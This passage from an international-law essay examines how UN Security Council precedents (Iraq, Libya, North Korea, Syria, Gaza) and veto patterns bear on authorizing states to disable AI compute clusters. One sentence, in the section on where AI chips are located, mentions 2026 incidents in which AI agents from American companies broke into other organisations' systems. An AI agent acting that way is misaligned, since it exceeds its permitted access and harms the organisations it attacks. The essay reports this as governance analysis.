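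In *Nada* (2012), the wording was too clear for that approach. The Council had imposed a travel ban on Youssef Nada, which confined him for years to the small Italian enclave inside Switzerland where he lived. Swiss investigators found the suspicions against him groundless, but Switzerland took four years to tell the Council's sanctions committee and did not seek humanitarian exceptions for him. The Court ruled that Switzerland had a little freedom in how it applied the ban and should have used it to reduce the harm to him.

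*Al-Dulimi* (2016) concerned an Iraqi whose assets Switzerland had frozen on the Council's orders. The Swiss courts had checked only that he was the person on the Council's list. The European Court held that they should have let him argue that his listing was arbitrary, because the resolution did not clearly rule out judicial review. One of its judges, Angelika Nussberger, called this a "fake harmonious interpretation" of the resolution. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* argues that the European courts have limited the practical effect of Article 103 too much. That worry is fair, since sanctions work badly if each country's judges can reopen them. But by Switzerland's own account Nada was the wrong man, and the Council offered him no court of its own.

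A European hospital that kept its records in a banned data centre could use these rulings if its government ordered network companies to cut the connection. It could argue that the government should have sought an exemption, as in *Nada*, or that nobody had checked whether its servers were involved in the training run, as in *Al-Dulimi*, though it could not have the resolution itself struck down. Its case would be much weaker if the resolution named the exact equipment and gave customers a way to retrieve their data. American courts do not have to follow these rulings, so a customer suing an American vendor in the United States would have less to rely on.

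### The argument that an old authorization can revive

States can stretch an authorization over time as well as in scope. In the best-known example, Resolution 678 of 29 November 1990 authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" against Iraq. They could use force to uphold Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". They could also use it to restore peace and security in the area. Graham points out that the Council does not usually authorize force for such a general purpose. Resolution 678 also set no end date, and twelve years later the United States and Britain relied on it to invade Iraq.

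The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, set out the reasoning in secret advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003. The Guardian later published the advice as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). The argument has four steps:

1. In Resolution 678, the Council authorized force to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687, it made a ceasefire depend on conditions that included Iraq's disarmament. This suspended the authorization without ending it, and no later resolution ended it.
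3. If Iraq breaks the conditions seriously enough, it destroys the basis of the ceasefire.
4. The suspended authorization then revives, and states can use force without a new one.

Britain and the United States disagreed about who could decide that Iraq had committed such a breach. Britain thought only the Council could, because the Council had set the conditions. The UN's legal counsel had taken the same view in an August 1992 opinion that supported revival in principle. The United States considered a breach an objective fact that any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared the American view.

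The two governments used force on this basis three times, each time with a weaker link to a decision by the Council.

| Use of force | What the Council had done beforehand | Who judged that force was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Air strikes, 13 to 18 January 1993 | Its president issued statements on 8 and 11 January that found a "material breach" and warned of serious consequences | The states that attacked, days after the Council had found a breach |
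| Air strikes, December 1998 | Unanimously condemned Iraq for ending cooperation with inspectors, in Resolution 1205, without authorizing force | The United States and Britain, while other permanent members objected |
| Invasion, March 2003 | Unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" in Resolution 1441, and arranged to meet again if inspectors reported a breach | The United States and Britain, without majority support in the Council |

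The strikes of 1998 affected how other governments negotiated Resolution 1441 in November 2002. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to declare Iraq in "material breach". Goldsmith later explained that Council members wanted a "firebreak" in the text, because they knew from 1998 that the two countries might otherwise treat the declaration as permission to attack at once. The Council therefore declared the breach in paragraph 1 and gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply in paragraph 2.

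The rest of the resolution was ambiguous. Under paragraph 4, any further failure to cooperate would be a further material breach and would be reported to the Council "for assessment". Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled the Council's warnings of "serious consequences". According to the Congressional Research Service, China, France and Russia said in a joint statement on the day of the vote that the resolution excluded any "automaticity" in the use of force.

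### The attorney general's advice

Goldsmith thought the revival argument was sound in principle, though he acknowledged that few academic lawyers accepted it. He found it harder to say whether the Council had to make another decision before states could attack.

The argument that no further Council decision was needed rested on the word "consider". France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required one, but the other negotiators rejected it. On this reading, the Council had decided in advance that any failure to cooperate would be a material breach. It only had to meet, and the old authorization would revive even if the meeting ended without agreement.

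The argument that another Council decision was needed rested on the word "assessment" and on the consequences of not requiring one. Goldsmith admitted that without this requirement, the Council's role would shrink to a formality, and states could go to war even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it. He was also uneasy about his evidence of the negotiations, which came mostly from American officials and a couple of telegrams, and which a court might refuse to consider.

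He concluded that a second resolution was the "safest legal course", but that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one. He added that he was not predicting this case would win in court. He also warned Blair that the case needed hard evidence that Iraq was not cooperating, that removing Saddam Hussein could not be the aim of the war, and that Britain could not ignore a veto by calling it unreasonable.

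On the same day, Britain, the United States and Spain circulated a revised draft of a second resolution. Under the draft, Iraq would lose its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. Britain or the United States could have vetoed any such conclusion, so the draft would in effect have let either of them decide that Iraq had failed. The draft did not have enough support, and the three governments never put it to a vote.

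Meanwhile Admiral Boyce, on behalf of the British armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, a senior government lawyer acting for the civil service, asked for a clearer answer than "a reasonable case". On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without another resolution. Four days later he told Parliament that Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441 together authorized force, as reported in The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq*. The invasion began on 20 March.

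### The case against revival

Many lawyers rejected Goldsmith's conclusion at the time. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to go to war, as Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*. The barristers Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy concluded that an attack without a new resolution would be unlawful, according to MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003).

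The British lawyer Henderson (2010) submitted a detailed rebuttal, *An Assessment of the UK's Legal Justification for the Use of Force*, to the official inquiry into the war. It challenges each stage of the argument.

Resolution 678 was about Kuwait. Its preamble shows that the "subsequent relevant resolutions" it authorized states to enforce were those the Council had adopted between August and November 1990. It would be strange for the Council to authorize states to enforce resolutions not yet written. No member mentioned disarmament when the Council adopted 678, and even Britain said that the Council was requiring Iraq to withdraw. Henderson accepts, however, that the phrase about restoring peace and security is broad enough to support a looser reading.

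Resolution 687 was meant to end the war. Council members called the ceasefire "permanent" and "definitive" when they voted for it. A month earlier, in Resolution 686, the Council had expressly kept the authorization to use force valid while Iraq met some initial conditions, but it included no such statement in 687. The statement in 686 would seem unnecessary if the authorization survived without one.

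Resolution 1441 did not use the phrase "all necessary means". Many Council members said it would be up to the Council to decide how to respond to a breach, and several stressed that reports of one should come from the inspectors, who never reported a material breach. Henderson accepts that the text alone might support a "reasonable case" for war, but argues that a resolution means what the Council's members collectively understood by it, not what one member would like. The rebuttal calls the invasion "at best, of questionable legality".

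The legal blog Head of Legal agrees that Resolution 1441 rules out automatic war, but finds the revival argument reasonable because the resolution provides only for further consideration, not a further decision.

The two sides are fairly close on the wording of Resolution 1441. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the authorization survived the 1991 ceasefire. No later resolution ended it, but that proves little because Britain or the United States could have vetoed any such resolution. An authorization without an end date can therefore last as long as one permanent member wants it to. And if any state can judge a breach for itself, as the United States maintained, the Council loses control of a war it approved for a different purpose.

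### What the Iraq Inquiry found

Sir John Chilcot led the British public inquiry into the Iraq War. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, Chilcot (2016) said the inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, because only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could settle that. But the inquiry found that the way the government had decided there was a legal basis was "far from satisfactory". It also found that peaceful options remained and that most Council members wanted inspections to continue. Chilcot said that Britain had been undermining the Council's authority, which Blair had claimed to be upholding.

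Goldsmith's argument depended on strong evidence that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity, and his advice had stressed that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* could not establish what Blair had based this on, and the letters did not mention the inspectors' views. The Cabinet then approved the war without written advice setting out the arguments on both sides, although a few members had seen Goldsmith's advice of 7 March.

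Britain had always held that only the Council could find a breach, but in 2003 its prime minister made the finding himself, in a one-sentence confirmation. The weapons he thought Iraq was hiding did not exist. The same thing could happen with AI chips. Suppose the Council authorized force against an illegal cluster, the state shut the cluster down, and five years later an intelligence agency reported a hidden one. A government that wanted to attack could claim that the old authorization had revived, on evidence that might be no better than Britain's in 2003.

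### How far did Resolution 1973 reach?

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces threatened the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with China, Russia, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. The resolution authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", and to enforce a ban on flights. It expressly ruled out a foreign occupation force.

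Air strikes began two days later, and NATO took command of the operation on 31 March, according to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. The operation was meant to protect civilians, but it ended with the fall of the government. The war continued until October, when rebels captured Gaddafi, who was killed the same day.

An article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian argued that states should interpret authorizations strictly because they are exceptions to a peremptory ban on force. It argued that the Libya authorization therefore did not permit anyone to target Gaddafi, and the head of the British armed forces publicly said that targeting him was not permitted. David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that the resolution gave no legal authority to remove Gaddafi "by military means".

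The broader reading relies on the words "under threat of attack". If Gaddafi's army would threaten cities for as long as it existed, protecting them could mean destroying tanks, supply depots and command posts far from any battle. The text supports that, but it offers much less support for continuing to bomb once the rebels were advancing on towns loyal to the government, where the rebels themselves could endanger civilians.

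In 2016 the Commons committee concluded that a limited intervention in Libya had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change" (Forces News, *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*). The government replied that its aim had always been to protect civilians, and that it was right to hit military sites after Gaddafi failed to observe a ceasefire (Middle East Eye, *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*). Both accounts could be true. A government can sincerely decide that civilians will never be safe under a particular ruler, which makes a broad purpose such as protecting civilians easy to stretch. Russia has since cited Libya when vetoing resolutions on Syria.

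### Drafting an authorization that is hard to stretch

The Council can name the states that may act. Under the model resolution on AI chips, as under Resolution 1973, any UN member can join by notifying the secretary-general. A stricter resolution would list the coalition's members, or require the Council's approval for new ones. The Council has named states before, when it authorized French forces to support UN missions in Mali, Ivory Coast and the Central African Republic. The drawback is that a named state may lose interest or change its government, leaving no willing state with permission to act.

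A resolution should specify the permitted acts as precisely as the actors. A mandate to "disable the AI chips at this site" would be harder to stretch than one to "protect the public from dangerous AI", which could cover the power station, the chip factory and perhaps the government that built them. Libya suggests that express exclusions are worth having, since the foreign occupation that the resolution ruled out did not happen, while the vaguer aim of protecting civilians kept expanding. A resolution on AI compute could exclude attacks on the power grid, on civilian storage and on the state's leadership. The drawback of a narrow text is that the coalition would need a new resolution if the operator moved the chips to another site.

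If the authorization has an end date, states that want to keep it must win another vote. A long mission is still possible, as in Bosnia, where the Council has renewed its authorization of force roughly once a year since the 1990s. But one permanent member can end the operation by vetoing its renewal, and a state that knows this may try to hide its chips until the date passes. The resolution should also provide expressly that the authorization ends permanently on its end date or when inspectors confirm that the chips are disabled, and that no later breach revives it. If Resolution 687 had included such a provision, the legal argument for invading Iraq would have been very hard to make.

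The hardest question is who decides that a breach has occurred. If the Council must decide, the text should say "decide" and not "consider", but then a veto can block action even after a blatant breach. If each state may decide for itself, the resolution risks a repeat of 2003. The model resolution leaves the decision to its inspection commission, which seems the best of the three options if the question is narrow and factual. Inspectors can report whether a cluster is still running, because they can measure its power use. They should not have to judge whether a state has "cooperated fully", because almost any shortcoming could count as a failure to do so.

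Even a narrow question would put the commission's head under heavy pressure, because the answer could start a war. In 2003, Hans Blix's job was only to report to the Council, yet governments on both sides searched his reports for support. A resolution could reduce this pressure by requiring several inspectors from different countries to sign the finding and publish their measurements. It could also delay any use of force for a few days after the finding, to give the state a last chance to switch the chips off.

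## How far does the Iraq case carry over to AI compute?

The Iraq case is evidence both about whether the Council has the legal power to make a state give up dangerous technology and about whether using that power would work against AI chips. The case alone does not settle the legal question, because Iraq had just lost a war and had formally accepted the Council's terms. But the Council has since made comparable decisions about North Korea, Syria and Gaza.

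| Decision | Vote | Charter basis | Did the target consent? | Who carried it out | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1718, North Korea, October 2006 | 15–0 | Chapter VII, Article 41 | No | All states, through sanctions | North Korea kept its weapons and held five more nuclear tests by 2017 |
| Resolution 2118, Syria, September 2013 | 15–0 | Article 25, with a warning of Chapter VII measures | Yes, under threat of American air strikes | UN and chemical weapons inspectors | Declared stockpile gone by mid-2014, but Syria later used sarin again |
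| Resolution 2803, Gaza, November 2025 | 13–0, with China and Russia abstaining | Disputed, probably Chapter VII | Disputed | The Board of Peace and a multinational force | Force not yet deployed, Hamas not yet disarmed |

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea is a better legal precedent than Iraq. On 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council decided that the country must abandon its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly. Unlike Iraq, North Korea had not lost a war, and its ambassador immediately rejected the resolution and walked out. The Council expressly relied on Article 41, so it plainly thought that it could order a state to disarm without the state's consent or the use of force.

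The Council also ordered North Korea to abandon its ballistic missile programme, although no treaty prohibited the country from having one. In 2009 it demanded an end to all launches that used ballistic missile technology, and in January 2013 it condemned North Korea for putting a satellite into orbit. The technology that launches a satellite can also deliver a warhead. The Council can therefore forbid a civilian activity because of what else the technology could do, and a ban on a large training run would rest on the same reasoning. The difference is that North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon, so the threat from its rockets was less hypothetical than the threat from a training run would be.

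The order failed. North Korea kept testing and now has dozens of warheads. The Council could make trade harder for North Korea, but it had no inspectors in the country and no member wanted to fight a war to enforce the resolution.

Syria is the opposite case. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then negotiated a disarmament plan with the Americans, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118 on 27 September. It recalled that Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions, and did not invoke Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice had said in its 1971 Namibia opinion that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement measures, so Article 25 was a sound basis for an order, though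 not for force.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, less than nine months after the vote. In Iraq, destroying the chemical weapons had taken until 1994. However, Syria kept some of its stocks hidden, as Iraq had, even though its government had agreed to disarm and its protector, Russia, had helped to arrange it. International investigators found Syria responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had promised in the event of a breach.

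### Gaza, a year after the vote

The Council's most recent attempt at disarmament was in Gaza, where it was dealing with an armed group rather than a state. On 17 November 2025 it endorsed Donald Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas. It authorized the Board of Peace, which Trump chairs, and the states working with the Board to set up an International Stabilization Force. The force's tasks include destroying military infrastructure and permanently decommissioning weapons, and it may use "all necessary measures".

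In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, the UN Security Council determined that the situation "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states", but it left out the usual statement that it was acting under Chapter VII. According to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025), the omission was deliberate and meant to satisfy a country in the region that did not want a clear Chapter VII precedent there. Chatham House still concludes that the resolution falls under Chapter VII, since the Council has no other power to authorize force. JCFA, a Jerusalem think tank, thinks the omission left the parties' obligations politically strong but legally non-binding.

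Both readings have some merit. Chatham House seems right that the force has a valid authorization. But the Council only "calls on" the parties to carry out the plan, which is weak language if it meant to bind them. An AI resolution would have to avoid this ambiguity, because a vendor's home government would need a clear order to rely on Article 103 or the exceptions in trade law.

It is also unclear who consented. The Palestinian Authority welcomed other states' support for the resolution, but Chatham House explains that the Authority's statement was deliberately not a legal act of consent. In the resolution, the Council "acknowledges" that the parties had accepted the plan, but Hamas rejected the resolution, as Middle East Eye reported, and denied having agreed to disarm. In July 2026, however, Hamas accepted a 15-point roadmap for giving up its weapons and handing over the government of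 Gaza, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

By then the plan had stalled. The Associated Press reported that Israel had not approved arrangements for a new Palestinian police force, and that this had delayed the international force (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*). Israel approved an "initial pilot" on 29 November 2026, after months of American pressure. Its foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda (Lee and Magdy, 2026, *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*). On 3 December the American general in charge said that up to 500 personnel would enter Rafah, which is under Israeli military control, within 60 days. The United States had reportedly wanted a force of 10,000.

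Israel says the only mission of the US-backed peacekeeping force for Gaza is to disarm Hamas. Cornwell (2026) notes in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* that the Security Council's mandate is broader and includes securing borders, protecting aid and training police. The mandate expires on 31 December 2027, and almost half of its term had passed before any troops arrived.

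The Gaza stabilization force needed the Security Council's authorization because many of the governments asked for troops had insisted on a UN mandate, but the authorization was not enough to make them volunteer for the dangerous part. When the Council voted, Russia's representative said that none of the potential contributors had agreed to enforce peace, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). If the Council authorized states to seize a data centre, governments might likewise vote for the resolution and then wait for others to send soldiers.

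These cases make the legal power fairly secure. The Council can order a state to disarm without its consent, can restrict technology that no treaty bans, and has done so with the support of all five permanent members. But all of the targets had weapons, and most had used or tested them. Supporters of a resolution against an AI programme would still have to show that the programme is a threat to the peace.

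### Few states with large clusters resemble Iraq

Iraq in 1991 was an unusually easy state to enforce a Security Council order against. Its army had just been defeated, it could hardly trade, and the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, had voted to authorize the war against it. Even so, Iraq deceived inspectors about its biological weapons for four years.

A state with 100,000 advanced AI chips is likely to be in a much stronger position than Iraq was in 1991. It has obtained several billion dollars and a great deal of electricity, and unless it smuggled the chips or makes its own, it has stayed on good enough terms with a chip vendor's government to buy them. A Gulf monarchy that hosts American data centres, for instance, has the United States as a protector and American companies as tenants or owners. Few of the countries that most resemble Iraq in 1991 have frontier-scale clusters.

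A state with a protector can still be disarmed. Russia helped disarm Syria because it preferred that to American air strikes. A state that relies on imported chips would also have more to lose from a supply ban than North Korea, which was already poor and isolated. Its government might stop one training run to keep the rest of its AI industry. Compliance is therefore more plausible than it was for North Korea, but it depends on the government valuing that run less than its future supply of chips.

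### Chips that also do civilian work

The inspectors could destroy Iraq's mustard-agent shells without disrupting civilian life because no hospital or bank depended on them. Civilian services may depend on a data centre, however. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in March 2026, people in the United Arab Emirates could not use various banking and food-delivery apps, according to Just Security. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed forces increasingly rely on commercial clouds, so the same building may serve soldiers and civilians.

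The inspectors in Iraq had to deal with some dual-use equipment, which they sorted mainly by what Iraq had done with it. That test is of little use for AI chips, because a chip that trained a dangerous model last week is identical to the one next to it that was translating documents. Inspectors would have to judge chips by how many are in one place or by what they are doing now.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that is smarter than humans at everything. Under their draft agreement, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous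 physical access, and would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Most civilian uses could continue.

AI compute is much closer to Iraq's chemical plants, which were monitored long term, than to its missiles, which were destroyed. The monitoring is probably the more useful precedent for AI chips because it let lawful factories stay open, though it depended on the government's cooperation.

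Another difference is that Iraq's weapons belonged to the Iraqi state, while a foreign company may own the chips in a target state's data centre. This could help, because the company's home government could order it to switch them off. But the company and its customers would lobby against the order and ask for compensation.

A government can also use chips located in another country. According to Just Security, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in October 2025. Microsoft did this without military force or a Council resolution. But the Israeli armed forces still had computing power, because they also used Amazon's cloud. UNSCOM could look for Iraq's weapons programmes in Iraq, whereas a government that lost its domestic data centres might rent chips abroad. The model resolution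 bans such rentals for this reason.

### Copied models and replacement chips

The hardest thing to control is a trained model's weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that determine how it behaves. They have no equivalent in the Iraqi case, because anyone with access to weights can copy them, whereas Iraq could not copy a missile it had hidden from UNSCOM. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An ordinary data-centre line, carrying ten gigabits a second, could send all of it abroad in less than 15 minutes.

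The Council is badly suited to preventing a state from copying its model weights elsewhere, because it can't act by surprise. Diplomats negotiate resolutions for days or weeks, drafts leak, and the final vote is public. A government that expected to lose its data centre would have time to send the weights to an embassy or a friendly country. Cutting the site's connections would help only if states did it before the weights were copied, and a courier could still carry them out on a few hard drives.

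Running a copy still takes chips, though far fewer than training the model did. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so the trillion-weight model would just fit within the unmonitored limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Those chips could serve the model to a small number of users, but they could not run thousands of agents at once or train its successor. Disabling a cluster can therefore stop an unfinished model, but once the model is finished, disabling the cluster can only limit how widely people use it.

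Chips are also easier to replace than Iraq's weapons plants, since a state can buy them rather than build them. But replacing them in large numbers would be hard. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion, and the state would have to smuggle them in and find the power to run them. Moving a few hundred chips in hand luggage and mislabelled crates would be much easier, but that many chips would also pose much less of a threat.

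UNSCOM's experience is encouraging. Using serial numbers from a single supplier, it accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 imported missiles. Similarly, a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and know who bought them, though not always where the chips ended up. If inspectors did equally well with 100,000 chips, they would fail to account for about 240. That would be far too few to repeat a frontier training run, but enough to run copies of a finished model.

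### What makes data centres easier to control

A large data centre is much harder to disguise than the biological weapons plant at Al Hakam. UNIDIR describes the biggest data centres as the size of small cities, difficult to hide and extremely costly to defend against physical attack. Scher and colleagues propose looking for chips through a combination of sales records, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

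Satellite images can help inspectors find a data center by showing its cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An operator could also spread a training run over several smaller sites, though training would be slower. The Council would therefore find the hardware more easily than UNSCOM did, but might have as much trouble proving what it was for.

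A remote command to disable chips, if one existed, would be a greater advantage, because the vendor could send it from abroad without anyone's permission at the site. In Iraq, guards could stop the whole inspection by keeping a gate shut, and in Gaza the international force waited more than a year for Israel to let it in. To use a remote command, the Council would instead need cooperation from the vendor's government, which for most of today's leading chips is the US government.

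Buyers who feared a Security Council order to disable their chips would look for chips without a remote off switch. An operator could also block the shutdown signal by disconnecting the cluster from the internet, unless the chips were built to stop when they lost contact.

### Can the Council act before a training run ends?

The Council can move quickly when its members agree, but it was slow to authorize force against Iraq.

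| Event | What the Council did | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Demanded withdrawal | 0 |
| | Banned nearly all trade with Iraq | 4 |
| | Let navies enforce the trade ban | 23 |
| | Authorized force to expel Iraq | 119 |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Ordered disarmament and imposed sanctions | 5 |
| Sarin attack at Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Ordered the removal of Syria's chemical weapons | 37 |

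Iraq then had 47 days to leave Kuwait, so states could not use force to expel it until 166 days after the invasion. The Council was responsible for only part of this delay. The United States and its allies also needed months to move an army to Saudi Arabia, and several governments wanted to give sanctions a chance. A coalition that only wanted to disable one building would need much less time to prepare.

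Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for many existing models. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format common for training, and developers usually get around 40% of that in practice. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in about seven hours. It would take little more than a day to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which Scher and colleagues put at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

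A run of 10²⁷ operations, nearer the scale of the largest recent models, would take the same cluster more than nine months. The newest chips are several times faster, and 100,000 of them could probably finish in two to four months. The Council took longer than that to authorize force against Iraq, so the run could finish before the Council acted, even if it learned about the run on the first day. If the run was secret, the Council might learn about it only from the finished model.

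The milder measures fit these timescales much better. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council demanded a withdrawal under Articles 39 and 40, and it could order a pause in training just as fast. If it adopted the model resolution five days after a credible warning, the operator would have to stop by day eight, and states could use force from about day 35. That would be early enough to interrupt a run of two to four months, unless states spent the first weeks arguing about the evidence. An invasion or a nuclear test is obvious to everyone, but a warning about a training run would probably come from an intelligence agency or an inspectorate, and other governments would want to check it.

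No Council procedure is fast enough to stop a training run that lasts only hours or days. Rules would have to be in force before the run started, with inspectors or a licensing system already at the site. After the run ended, the Council could still act to limit how many copies of the model were running and to stop the same operator from training a stronger one.

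## Would a veto block authorization in the cases that matter?

However fast the Council can act, a resolution fails if one permanent member votes against it. Someone who doubts that the Council could ever authorize states to disable AI compute might argue as follows:

1. The most dangerous AI programmes are in the permanent members or their close partners.
2. Permanent members veto coercive measures against themselves and their partners.
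3. The Council therefore cannot authorize disabling where it is most needed.

The objection is mostly right about where the programmes are. It is also right that permanent members would veto action against themselves, but they have abandoned their partners more often than it assumes.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Nobody has a reliable ranking of AI programmes by danger, so this section uses the amount of compute in each country instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gives each country's share as of March 2025. Its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so one more large system could have changed the shares noticeably, but Pilz and colleagues checked the country figures against other data and think they are broadly right.

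The research group Epoch AI has since estimated national shares from customs records, and summarises the work in *Geopolitics of AI*. It counts ownership separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used data up to 2024 to identify 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. It recorded the nationality of the companies that run the sites or sell cloud services from them.

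| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest companies only) | Just over 5% | Under 25%, including other American companies |
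| Data-centre projects outside the US by operator, weighted by value | 48% | 5% | 47%, including 36% with no identified operator |

Two permanent members, the United States and China, host more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and Britain and France have part of the rest. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

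China's share is smaller when counted by ownership than by location, probably because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither count includes chips Chinese companies rent in other countries.

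American companies run much of the AI compute outside the United States and China. They operated 18% of the projects that Richardson and colleagues found, but 48% by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 56% by value. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because information about Chinese data centres is scarce. A company's home government does not have full control of a site just because the company runs it. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither the location of a firm's headquarters nor the place where it operates is enough to establish government control.

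These figures support the claim that the largest programmes are in permanent members. The incidents of 2026 also support it, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems came from American companies. But a programme does not need a large share of the world's compute to be dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips are equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size in the model resolution, would be 0.5% of that. The 18% outside the United States and China would be enough for about 36 such clusters, though that compute is divided among many owners in many countries.

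### Whom the vetoes have protected

The counts below come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) and the subjects from Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). A draft vetoed by two members counts as two vetoes.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Since 1990 | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 156 | 42 | New UN members in the Cold War, later Syria |
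| United States | 94 | 27 | Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | Southern Africa |
| China | 22 | 19 | Syria, always alongside Russia |
| France | 18 | 0 | Southern Africa |

Vetoes in September and October 2026 brought Russia's total to at least 158 and China's to at least 23.

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member or authorized force against one. In September 2022 Russia vetoed a draft condemning its attempt to annex parts of Ukraine. In 1986 the United States vetoed a draft calling on it to comply with a court judgment about its attacks on Nicaragua, and Britain and France used their vetoes during the Suez crisis of 1956. Most of these drafts carried no consequence worse than criticism, so a draft ordering the destruction of a permanent member's data centres would have no chance of passing.

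Permanent members also protect their partners. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed all eighteen failed drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten. For more than fifty years, the United States has used its veto mainly to block decisions it considers harmful to Israel.

Permanent members sometimes allow measures against states they usually protect. The United States, Britain and France had strong economic ties with South Africa, and between 1974 and 1981 they jointly vetoed ten drafts about South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. But in 1977 they let the Council impose a compulsory arms embargo on South Africa. Russia agreed to Syria's chemical disarmament in 2013, as the previous section described. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, yet it voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons from 2006 to 2017. Russia and China each had their own reasons to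 want these weapons gone or at least contained.

Permanent members cast 47 vetoes from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years, according to Security Council Report. In 2024 they defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986, while the Council adopted 46 resolutions. But many of the adopted resolutions were routine renewals, and a government that expects a veto often doesn't put its draft to a vote. The totals therefore make the Council look more cooperative than it is.

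### Vetoes against monitoring

A permanent member that has voted for an order can later block UN monitoring of compliance with it. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how states were applying and evading the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel's mandate ended a month later. The sanctions had no end date and remained in force. Russia had voted for them, but by 2024 it was using North Korean missiles and shells in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating those arms transfers.

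The same thing happened over Iran. The Council's sanctions on Iran had returned in September 2025 through snapback, a rule in the 2015 nuclear deal that restored them automatically. The United States proposed renewing the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September 2026. Eleven members voted in favour, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The asset freezes and the arms ban remained legally binding.

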